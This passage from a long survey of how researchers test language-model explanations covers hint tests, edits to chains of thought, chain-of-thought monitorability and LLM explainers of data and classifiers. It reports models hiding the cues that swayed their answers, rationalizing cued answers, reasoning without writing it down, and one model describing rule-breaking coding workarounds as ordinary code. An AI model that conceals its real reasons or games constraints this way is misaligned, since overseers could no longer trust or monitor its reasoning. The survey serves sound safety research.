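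A model can also improve its score by changing its behavior instead of its explanations. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which also trains models on simulatability, gives the example of a model that refuses exactly those prompts that contain the word "bomb", which is perfectly predictable but a poor policy. Hase and Potts check for such changes with a second judge that sees the model's answers but not its reasoning. In the experiments with cues, this judge did about as well before and after training, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

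The results were weaker when a language model wrote varied follow-up questions, with accuracy rising by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, the judge that didn't see the reasoning improved too, meaning that the model's answers had become more predictable but its reasoning had not become more informative. Without that judge, the improvement would have looked like more faithful reasoning. There was no gain on a fifth dataset, MMLU.

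The reward can also encourage the behavior that the reasoning is supposed to reveal. A judge that hasn't seen the reasoning rarely predicts that a cue changed the answer, so reasoning usually gets the high weight only when the cue did change it. Hase and Potts found that a weight above 5 could make cues more influential. At a weight of 5, their influence stayed roughly constant in large enough models.

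The improvement carried over to new cues and, for a smaller model, to three new datasets. But training on cues didn't help with the varied questions, and training on the varied questions didn't help with cues. Training on cues also helped little when the cue argued against an answer. A combined score for detections and false alarms rose from 53% to 57% for those cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that argued for an answer. When the cue was in the follow-up question instead of the original, the model had to guess in advance which cue to discuss, and it often discussed the wrong one. The models seem to have learned to report particular kinds of influence rather than to describe their reasoning in general.

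Each experiment also appears to use the same judge for training and testing. Testing with a different judge could show whether the trained reasoning is equally informative to other readers. Dingeto did a similar test of natural language autoencoders, using an independent reconstructor.

### From prediction to faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues call NSG a measure of faithfulness, but an explanation can improve predictions without describing how the model reached its answer. It may reveal the answer to the follow-up question, or supply facts that would lead any competent model to the same answer.

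Both seem to have happened in a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). A judge had to predict a model's answer to a follow-up question about the same Wikipedia passage as the original question. In one case, the follow-up asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the judge first predicted a date. After seeing the model's reasoning on the original question, which noted that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The reasoning had corrected the judge's reading of the passage, and any careful reader would have reached the same conclusion.

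Hong and Roth used each model's reasoning to predict the other models' answers. Llama 3 8B's chains of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24 percentage points for its own answers and by an average of 18 points for other models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama. Explanations that the models wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points. Chains of thought may have done better because they repeat more of the passage. Quoting the sentence that an attribution method rated most important added 17 points for Llama, but a fluent rewording of the same evidence added less than 2.

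Other tests rank the two kinds of self-explanation differently. Chen and colleagues, and Hong and Roth in their StrategyQA study, found no clear difference between chains of thought and explanations written after the answer. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models gave to users were more predictive than their chains of thought, which were about five times as long. Which kind of explanation seems more faithful may therefore depend on the follow-up questions.

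A follow-up question is a poor test of an explanation if it changes the original question so little that the reader can predict the answer without the explanation, or so much that the answer depends on other knowledge. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues found that NSG fell steadily as they allowed more features to change. On questions about social stereotypes, with follow-ups written by a language model, NSG was only 9% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B.

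Another way to remove the advantage of general competence is to choose follow-up questions on which models disagree. Hase and Potts tried to select varied questions that the judge and the model would answer differently, so the judge couldn't rely on its own view. Before training, the reasoning improved the judge's accuracy by only about 1.5 points on SNLI and on a dataset of ethical judgments, compared with gains of 4 to 11 points in Mayne and colleagues' study. The tasks and judges differ, so this is weak evidence, but like the comparisons between models, it suggests that much of what makes explanations predictive is not specific to the model that wrote them.

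Even an explanation that passes all these controls may name the wrong cause. The bank's file numbers predicted its decisions because they matched the postcodes, and features of real people are correlated in the same way. Suppose a model relies on an employee's age but its explanation cites seniority. Only follow-up questions that change one without the other can expose the error, and real records may contain few such cases. Changing two features at once creates a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, and explained this mainly by her executive job. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman with the same job. The explanation left out something that mattered, but this pair of questions can't show whether it was race, marital status or the combination.

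## Testing written reasoning with hints and edits

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by adding a single cause themselves. In a *hint test*, they ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that suggests an answer, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the note probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

### Counting the mentions

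Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, and researchers then add a hint to each question that points to an answer the model did not choose. The model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions and mentions the hint in its explanation for 72 of them. The raw rate of mentioning the hint is 72/200, or 36%.

Some of those 200 answers would have changed by chance even without the hint. The options without a hint give an estimate of how many. If the model also switched to one of the two remaining options on 40 questions, that is 20 for each option, so about 20 of the switches to the hinted answer were probably chance too. With n options,

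corrected rate = mentions / [switches to the hinted answer − other switches / (n − 2)]

which gives 72 / (200 − 20), or 40%. The correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options, but the hinted answer may be a more tempting mistake than the others. Asking each question several times without the hint gives a better estimate and costs more. Hase and Potts use questions with only two options, so that every switch is clearly toward the cue or away from it, but this leaves no spare option for estimating chance. OpenAI does not report a hint-type result at all if fewer than 10% of the problems show an effect.

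A model could score 100% by blaming the hint every time. Hase and Potts's combined score for detections and false alarms guards against this:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers the judge detects × share of uninfluenced answers it clears)

If a judge who reads the reasoning detects 40% of the influenced answers and correctly identifies 90% of the others as uninfluenced, G-mean is √(0.4 × 0.9), or 0.6. If the model's reasoning always attributes the answer to the cue and the judge believes it, the judge identifies none of the uninfluenced answers correctly, so G-mean is 0.

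### What models leave out

Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. For one cue, they reordered the options in the worked examples at the start of the prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then chose "(A)" more often on new questions and wrote reasoning to support it. One question was whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is plausible. Without the cue, the reasoning was that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. When the cue favored "implausible", the reasoning was that "the eighteen" probably belonged to American football or golf. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that followed a cue, and only one explanation mentioned the cue.

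Atanasova and colleagues (2023) inserted words into the input, kept the cases where the model's prediction changed, and checked whether the explanation mentioned the new words. They also built new inputs from the reasons given in explanations and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. Mayne and colleagues object that random insertions often produce irrelevant or unnatural text, which is also the main objection to deleting words.

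Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) then tested models trained to reason at length before answering. The hints included an authority's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, an answer in the question's metadata, an answer in the grading code, and an answer that the prompt described as obtained without authorization. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

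Mayne and colleagues argue that tests like these will stop working because better models are harder to mislead, which leaves researchers fewer switched answers to study. They quote Anthropic's statement in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Hints still change the answers of many models, though. The cues Hase and Potts used in training changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and the cues they held back for testing changed 16%.

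### Who decides what counts as a mention

Some more recent results look much better, but they depend heavily on how researchers count mentions of the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 questions, each with five kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the total. Young scored these chains of thought in three ways. A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found a mention in 74.4%. Passing the remaining cases to three language models, which decided by majority vote, raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, as the only judge of every case, accepted 69.7%.

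For DeepSeek-R1 the three rates were 91.6%, 94.8% and 74.8%, compared with the 39% Anthropic reported. The two studies used different prompts and versions of the model, so the judge can't account for the whole difference. But the gap between 94.8% and 74.8% comes entirely from the scoring, because the chains of thought were the same.

The pipeline and Sonnet disagreed much more about some hints than others:

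| Hint | Switched answers | Pipeline | Sonnet | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 2,034 | 97% | 54% | 0.06 |
| Earlier answer | 650 | 69% | 36% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60% | 70% | 0.36 |
| Grading code | 2,829 | 81% | 78% | 0.42 |
| Unauthorized information | 3,232 | 88% | 79% | 0.35 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

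κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On opinion hints, the pipeline and Sonnet gave the same verdict 56.5% of the time. But two judges with the same acceptance rates, 97% and 54%, would agree 53.7% of the time by chance, so Cohen's κ is only 0.06 (0.028/0.463).

On these hints, the pipeline accepted 883 chains of thought that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that the pipeline rejected. Young interprets this to mean that the pipeline accepts any mention of the hint, while Sonnet checks whether the reasoning presents the hint as a reason for the answer. If a model writes "The professor suggests B, but let me check", works through the problem and arrives at B, then on this interpretation the pipeline would accept the reasoning but Sonnet might not. The companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), gave Sonnet the same prompt template as an earlier stage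 of the scoring. Much of the gap may therefore come from the text patterns, which count a match as faithful before any language model reads the case.

Which count is better depends on the purpose. All these answers changed when the hint appeared, so reasoning that mentions the hint and then credits the answer to independent work is probably misleading. That favors Sonnet's stricter standard for measuring faithfulness. But someone looking for suspicious answers may only need to know that the reasoning mentions the hint. Young had no human labels to show how often each judge applied its own standard correctly. *Lie to Me* calls labeling at this scale prohibitive, but labels for a few hundred cases would still have helped.

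The choice also affects how models rank on faithfulness. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the pipeline and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, so the broad order was similar.

### Editing the reasoning

A hint test measures how the input affects the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether the reasoning, in turn, affects the answer. They edited the model's chain of thought and had the model answer from the edited version.

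Suppose we ask a model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. The model writes, "85 minutes is 1 hour and 25 minutes. An hour after 9:40 is 10:40. Another 25 minutes makes it 11:05."

| Edit | In the example | What the result can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Keep only the first sentence | If the answer is still 11:05, the model didn't need the later steps |
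| Insert a mistake | Write "1 hour and 35 minutes" and let the model continue | If the answer becomes 11:15, the model used that step |
| Paraphrase | Give the same steps in other words | If the answer changes, the exact wording may have carried extra information |
| Replace with filler | Put a row of dots in place of the text | If the answer is still 11:05, the model didn't need the content |

Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. Dots in place of the reasoning didn't improve accuracy the way real reasoning did, so the benefit came from the content and not just from the extra computation that more tokens allow. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of the eight tasks, but more than 60% of the time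 on algebra word problems.

A written step may accurately describe a model's reasoning even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. Asked for 2+3, a model may write "two and three make five" and still answer 5 after researchers delete the sentence. It didn't need to write the step, but it may have done the same thing internally. Inserting a mistake is also hard to interpret, because the model can notice the error and recover. Young cites work by Yee and colleagues which found that faithful and unfaithful recovery involve different mechanisms.

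A changed answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful either. In the Rooney example, the claim about American football may have led the model to answer "implausible". If so, replacing that claim with a correct one about soccer might change the answer, and the reasoning would pass the edit test. It would still fail the hint test, because the order of the options had led the model to write the claim.

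### What the tests have in common

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs on one input with its outputs on another, so they show whether the model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other. A model could be consistent even if its explanations describe a process quite unlike the one it uses. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several of the tests on the same models, the results differed from test to test.

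Parcalabescu and Frank also proposed a measure, CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two. If "dull" determined a review's rating but had little effect on the explanation, the score would be low. CC-SHAP doesn't require choosing an input edit in advance. However, the same tokens can contribute to both outputs through different processes, and Parcalabescu and Frank also present CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency.

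Their objection is right about what the tests can establish, but inconsistency is still informative. If a hint changes the answer and the explanation presents a different reason as sufficient, the explanation is at least incomplete, whatever happened inside the model. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that an explanation is complete.

The choice of test affects whether larger models seem more faithful. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their reasoning on most tasks. Mayne and colleagues cite one later study in which faithfulness rose with size and another in which it fell, and describe Parcalabescu and Frank's results as mixed. Hase and Potts found that larger models were no more faithful before special training. Some of these differences may arise because larger models can answer more questions without writing out the steps, and their reasoning then scores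 as less faithful on an edit test.

### Whether an explanation has to mention the hint

People who treat an omitted hint as unfaithfulness have a strong case when the explanation gives other reasons. A letter about debts would mislead the bank's applicant even if every statement about the debts were true. The model may also have the relevant information internally, as Denamganaï found with a probe.

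The opposing view is that every readable explanation leaves something out, and that a hint test picks the kind of influence that is easiest to omit. A model can copy an answer from a hint without working anything out, so nothing has to appear in its written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues argue this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), where they distinguish reasoning that rationalizes an answer from reasoning the model needs to compute it. If a harmful act takes many steps that the model can't work out internally, the model has to write some of them down, and a monitor can read them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), likewise recommend reading chains of thought for signs of intended misbehavior. They accept that this will miss some cases and warn that it may stop working as developers change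 how they build models.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A 25% mention rate is a good reason not to rely on a chain of thought to show whether an irrelevant detail swayed a medical or legal answer. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model could plan a long cyberattack without writing anything incriminating. The hint test would also be more useful to both sides if researchers separated explanations that only omit the hint from those that replace it with another reason, because counting mentions treats a blank chain of thought and the story about American football as equally unfaithful.

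The argument from necessity depends on what a model can do without writing, and edit tests can help measure this. As a model becomes able to do more without writing, its chain of thought can become less informative, even if the model never tries to hide anything.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

This now seems to be happening. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning in its chain of thought. This is partly why Anthropic's interpretability team is focusing more on monitoring activations.

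OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar change. With reasoning switched off, Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models, including some where it must answer immediately with a number and so can't write out the steps in its answer. The system card also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can complete without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. This is close to Lanham and colleagues' filler test, except that the model wrote the filler itself.

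*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed three kinds of test that OpenAI uses to measure how informative a model's reasoning is. The first adds a hint or makes another controlled change, and a judge model has to tell whether the change influenced the answer. The second uses problems with only a few possible solutions, and the judge has to identify the steps the model took. In the third, the judge predicts a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score, the square of G-mean, is the share of positive cases the judge detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears, so 80% and 90% give 0.72.

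When the judge could read only the chain of thought and the input, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference came from Astra writing less, sometimes nothing, and the gap was smaller for longer chains of thought. This fits the view that reasoning is more informative when a model writes enough of it. OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in unrelated text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

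Length doesn't fully explain the difference, because on two of the tests, one about destructive actions and one about a patient's opinion, Astra's longer chains of thought were still less informative than Sol's. The added information shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them with what looked like independent reasons, much as in Turpin and colleagues' examples. On some coding tasks that a model could complete only by breaking the rules, Sol wrote openly about bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organization. OpenAI considers Astra's wording more ambiguous, but not necessarily a deliberate attempt to conceal the workaround.

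On the patient-opinion test, however, Astra's final answers mentioned using the added information more often than Sol's did. Checking only the chain of thought would rank Sol as more faithful on this test, while checking only the final answer would rank Astra higher.

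## Testing explanations that language models give of data and of other models

In tests of self-explanations, one language model is both the target and the explainer. Researchers also use language models to explain data and other kinds of models. In what Singh and colleagues call dataset explanation, a language model states in words what distinguishes two sets of records or predicts an outcome, such as which headlines get the most clicks. Language models also explain predictions by other kinds of models, such as credit-scoring classifiers, to readers who want reasons rather than a table of numbers.

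These explanations are easier to check against a right answer than explanations of a language model's internals, because people can read new records and decide whether a claim fits them. Researchers can also generate data from a rule they chose and check whether the explainer finds it. Some classifiers are simple enough that researchers can tell from the weights which inputs they use.

### From a sample to a tested hypothesis

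Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, built a system called D5 that compares two collections of text. The user supplies a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. The system works with half of each collection and never sees the other half. GPT-3 reads random samples and proposes 60 hypotheses, each of which is true or false of a single text, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia". A judge model labels texts by each hypothesis, and the system keeps the hypotheses on which the two collections clearly differ. People then label texts from the unseen half to measure a hypothesis's *validity*:

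V = average of T over collection A − average of T over collection B

Here T is how certain the labelers are, from 0 to 1, that the hypothesis is true of a text.

Suppose a news site holds out 500 popular and 500 unpopular headlines, and a language model proposes 20 hypotheses from the rest. The judge finds that 80 of the popular headlines and 50 of the unpopular ones express surprise, so V is 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06. If surprise were equally common in both groups, the typical chance difference would be

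√[0.13 × 0.87 × (1/500 + 1/500)] = 0.021

where 0.13 is the share of all 1,000 headlines that express surprise. The real difference is 2.8 times as large, which would happen by chance about 0.5% of the time (p = 0.005).

That would be good evidence if only one hypothesis were tested. But with 20 hypotheses and the usual threshold of 0.05, one would pass on average even if all of them were false. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025, so the hypothesis about surprise fails. If 60 popular and 110 unpopular headlines contain a question, p is about 0.00003, so the hypothesis about questions passes.

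The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of false findings among those the researcher keeps. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth one with k/20 of the share the researcher will accept. If surprise has the third-smallest p-value and the researcher accepts 10% false findings, the threshold for surprise is 3/20 × 0.10 = 0.015, and surprise passes.

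D5 produced 3,296 discoveries on 675 real problems. Because human labels are expensive, Zhong and colleagues checked only 21, of which 13 passed after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 10%. They had chosen those 21 partly because they looked likely to pass, so the result doesn't show how many of the others would. One discovery that passed was that customers of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary complained about legroom more often than the main airline's customers did. The difference was 0.38 according to the judge model but 0.16 according to people. In four of the five examples detailed in the paper, the judge's figure was more than twice the human one. Selection may explain part of the gap, since the system proposed and filtered its hypotheses on the same half of the data.

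### How many hypotheses hold up

A language model can read only a small sample of a large dataset at once. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses statistics to find the patterns and a language model only to put them into words. Its method, HypotheSAEs, converts each text into a list of numbers and trains a sparse autoencoder on these lists. A regression picks the autoencoder's features that best predict the outcome. GPT-4o then describes each feature, using texts on which the feature is strongly or weakly active, and this description becomes the hypothesis.

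A feature may predict the outcome well but have a poor description. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with a property and texts without it. Then

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − q) / u

Here q is the lower of two shares: the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, and the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description. The quantity u is the lower of the share of texts that don't activate the feature and the share that don't fit the description. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of headlines, and those headlines are popular 30 percentage points more often than the rest. If 90% of the headlines that fit the description activate the feature, and 80% of the headlines that activate it fit the description, then q is 0.8 and u is 0.9. The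 loss is at most 0.2/0.9, or about 22 points, so headlines that fit the description must still be popular at least about 8 points more often than those that don't.

The final test uses the description, not the feature, so a description that is wrong about the feature can still correctly explain the data. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are well suited to discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones, as in the steering comparisons.

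Movva and colleagues used their method, HypotheSAEs, to generate 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: pairs of headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. GPT-4o-mini labeled held-out texts, and a regression included all 20 hypotheses at once, so two versions of the same idea would be less likely to be significant. After a Bonferroni correction, 45 of the 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. The difference was largest on headlines, where HypotheSAEs produced 15 significant hypotheses and the other methods produced five, three and one.

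Statistically significant hypotheses can still be weak predictors. The most predictive significant hypotheses about headlines had an AUC of only 0.58 (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1), and all 20 together reached 0.69. The significance tests also rely on GPT-4o-mini's labels being correct, and the gap between D5's judge and its human labelers gives some reason to doubt that they are.

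A hypothesis can also predict well because it is trivial. HypoGeniC, a competing method, predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but one of its most predictive hypotheses was that the review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating. Zhong and colleagues deal with this by having people rate each discovery's relevance to the user's goal separately from its validity.

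### Recovering planted patterns

Researchers can use held-out data to check whether a hypothesis is true, but they need data with known patterns to find out what the explainer missed. Zhong and colleagues made 300 pairs of collections that differed in one relevant way, such as sports versus art, and in a more obvious irrelevant way, such as English versus French. With GPT-4 proposing hypotheses, D5 recovered the relevant difference 27% of the time. This fell to 15% when GPT-4 wasn't given the goal, and to 8% when it was given the goal but no judge checked the hypotheses against the data.

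Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, used more complicated rules. In one task, a student gets into college with an A in math and at least one publication. The explainer reads descriptions of students and has to work out which facts matter and how they combine. The researchers made the tasks harder by flipping some outcomes, adding irrelevant facts, combining more conditions or expressing the facts indirectly. The discovery rate covers both the relevant facts and their relationship to the outcome, according to HypoBench's *Evaluation Methods* page. For the best model, it was 93.8% in the simplest cases and 38.8% in the hardest.

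*Searching for What Matters* (2026) gives the explainer a table with at least a million rows and 53 to 65 variables, and doesn't tell it where to look. An explainer might claim that customers who last bought something over 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave. Because a simulation generated the table, the evaluator can test this claim by changing the time since the last purchase and measuring the effect on 60,000 simulated pairs of cases. The explainer can therefore also get credit for true claims about effects that the researchers didn't deliberately plant.

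Across 15 tables with 351 planted mechanisms, the best system recovered 51% of the mechanisms, and 47% of its claims were correct. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, recovered 39%, and 31% of its claims were correct. The best system missed 172 mechanisms. For 119 of them, it had found a relevant variable but misdescribed the form or size of that variable's effect. An evaluation that checked only for the right variables would have missed most of these errors.

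Some newer evaluations rely more on preferences between hypotheses. *Before the Action* (2026) ranks 15 language models mainly by comparing their hypotheses in pairs across 988 cases. This separates the models more finely than scoring each hypothesis against a rubric does, but a preferred hypothesis may still fail on new data.

### Findings the explainer already knew

A language model's training text includes a lot about what makes headlines popular and how Democrats and Republicans differ, so the model can often propose a true hypothesis without using the data it is asked to explain. In one HypoBench task, the rule planted in the data was that people who criticize conservative institutions, advocate social justice and oppose corporate tax cuts tend to vote Democratic. An explainer proposed that support for universal healthcare and climate action indicates a Democratic voter. This is probably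 true of real voters, but neither position is part of the planted rule.

A hypothesis can be true even if the explainer recalled it instead of discovering it in the data. If it holds on new records, a researcher who only wants an accurate description can use it. But recall can make an explainer look better at discovery than it is, and the explainer may fail on data where the usual pattern doesn't hold.

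Planted patterns can also be easy to guess, so they don't fully solve this problem. In *Searching for What Matters*, a language model that couldn't run code recovered 33% of the planted mechanisms, not much less than Claude Code did. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the mechanisms and Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for them, and the two models may tend to suggest the same causes for an outcome. Testing the methods on larger tables helps show whether they use the data. As the tables grew from 10,000 rows to 10 million, the best method's combined score for correct claims and recovered mechanisms rose from 0.44 to 0.61, while most of the others' scores stayed flat or fell. Those other methods either relied little on the data or couldn't make use of so much of it.

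Another check is to test the explainer on data without the pattern. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) divided 20 texts arbitrarily into two groups and asked a language model how the groups differed. In one test, its answers had an average similarity of 0.40 to the planted differences, where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related. HypotheSAEs' usual way of selecting features scored 0.38. A score of that size is therefore no evidence that the explainer found the pattern.

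In HypotheSAEs, GPT-4o describes each feature without seeing the outcomes, which gives some protection against it repeating findings it already knows. Movva and colleagues also added five hypotheses from an earlier study of the same headlines to their regression, and all 15 of their own significant hypotheses remained significant. The 15 were therefore not just restatements of the earlier five, although GPT-4o may have known other findings.

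### Prediction without causation

Xu and colleagues cite a study in which talk of national parks predicted a US politician's party because public land is unevenly distributed across states. Suppose Republicans from western states give 800 speeches and Democrats from those states give 200, and 20% of each group's speeches mention parks. In eastern states, Republicans give 200 speeches and Democrats give 800, and 5% of each group's speeches mention parks. Overall, 17% of Republican speeches mention parks (170 of 1,000), compared with 8% of Democratic ones (80 of 1,000). The hypothesis that Republicans mention parks more would easily pass a test on held-out speeches, even though both parties mention them at the same rate within each region.

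Xu and colleagues remove such differences by subtracting each region's average from both the feature and the outcome before selecting features. They also give more weight to small groups. This method scored 0.73 in the test where HypotheSAEs' usual selection scored 0.38. It fails when a pattern reverses between groups, so they use a different regression for those cases that allows each feature's effect to vary.

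Experts rated hypotheses about real speeches and classroom transcripts for helpfulness. Those that only the new method found averaged 3.10 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for those that only the old method found, but each average covers just five hypotheses. The new method adjusts only for factors that a researcher thinks to name, and Xu and colleagues don't treat its results as causal.

Even randomized data may not show why one headline got more clicks than another. The headlines came from experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed readers one of two headlines for the same article, so a difference in clicks was due to the headline. But a headline that expresses surprise may also be longer or more personal, and the experiments did not vary surprise separately from these other features.

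### Writing new stimuli from an explanation

One way to test an explanation is to run a new experiment that varies the property it names. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) did this for explanations of brain activity. Three people had listened to 20 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. For each *voxel*, a small cube of brain tissue, the researchers trained a regression to predict the response from a language model's activations on the story. They then found the phrases for which the regression predicted the strongest response, and a language model summarized these phrases in a short explanation, such as "food preparation".

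The researchers tested the descriptions by having a language model write new stories in which each paragraph focused on one description. The same people then read the stories in the scanner. Of 51 voxels, 41 responded more to the paragraph written for them than to the others, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The average increase was 0.2 standard deviations, while the researchers estimated that the largest achievable increase for a typical voxel was 0.4 to 0.7.

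The method could also distinguish regions that seem alike. Three regions are known to respond to places, and a story written for any one of them activated all three. The researchers looked for descriptions that would activate only one region. "Location names" worked for one region and "unappetizing foods" for another, but they found nothing that worked for the third. Few people would have thought "unappetizing foods" a plausible description of a region that responds to places.

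Some voxels didn't respond to their paragraphs, even though the paragraphs matched the descriptions and the regressions predicted strong responses. The researchers concluded that the regressions were probably wrong about those voxels, so a description could fit the regression without fitting the brain. Voxels responded more reliably when regressions built from two different language models agreed about them.

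As with swaps inside a model, the wording of an explanation can still be wrong. One voxel's description was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues think such a voxel more likely responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. A story about birthdays would activate the voxel in either case, so the next experiment should use a story about a different kind of gathering.

### Explaining another model's prediction

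The same methods can describe a model when applied to its outputs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used them to compare chatbots and found, for example, that requests for more context are much more common in Grok-4's outputs than in GPT-5's. Explaining a single prediction instead requires identifying which parts of one input mattered.

*Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* (Kroeger et al., 2023) tested whether a language model could explain the predictions of ordinary classifiers. The language model was given examples of a classifier's behavior, including its predictions for slightly altered inputs, and asked which features mattered. It named the most important feature with 72% accuracy on average across four datasets and two classifiers. A later version, *In-Context Explainers* (2023), added text data and again found language models comparable to the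 best attribution methods. Naming the most important feature is only part of an explanation, because it doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction.

A language model may also explain a classifier from general knowledge instead of from examples of the classifier's behavior. For instance, it may attribute a refused loan to debt because debt matters to most lenders, even if the bank's classifier uses only postcodes. Replacing the column names with letters would help show whether the language model is using the examples. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested three commercial language models on credit-risk classifiers, using some prompts with only instructions and others with worked examples. If the answers are the same with and without examples of the classifier's behavior, they probably come from general knowledge.

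A safer approach is to calculate the attributions with a standard method such as SHAP and have the language model only put them into words. In *How good is my story?* (2024), one language model writes the account from a SHAP table, and a second extracts its claims so that the researchers can check them against the table. Suppose the table for a refused loan is:

| Feature | Value | Contribution to approval |
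|---|---|---|
| Debt as a share of income | 45% | −0.30 |
| Income | $38,000 | +0.12 |
| Years in current job | 9 | −0.08 |

The language model writes, "The main reason was a debt ratio of 45%. Nine years in the same job counted in the applicant's favor, and so, to a lesser extent, did income." Both stated values are correct, so value accuracy is 2/2. Sign accuracy is 2/3, because the years in the job counted against the applicant. Rank accuracy is 1/3, because only debt is ranked correctly.

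*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) calculates each accuracy only over features for which the account gives the relevant information. Leaving out the income therefore did not lower the score, and an account can score higher by giving fewer numbers. The paper also warns that language models may reverse signs that seem counterintuitive, as in this example, and may do so more for some groups of people than for others.

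In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a simple program compares the extracted claims with the table and reports which features have the wrong rank, sign or value, so that the language model can correct the errors. The comparison is exact, but a mistake in extracting the claims can make the program report an error that isn't in the account.

A perfect score means only that the account matches the attribution method. In Rawal and colleagues' diabetes case, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give body mass index different signs, so an account that correctly reported SHAP's sign would be wrong according to Integrated Gradients.

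Language models also add reasons that the table doesn't contain, such as that a long time in one job suggests low earnings growth. *How good is my story?* explores using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, to check these additions. Low perplexity may show that a reason is familiar, but a familiar reason can still be wrong about this classifier.

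## Tests where the right answer was planted

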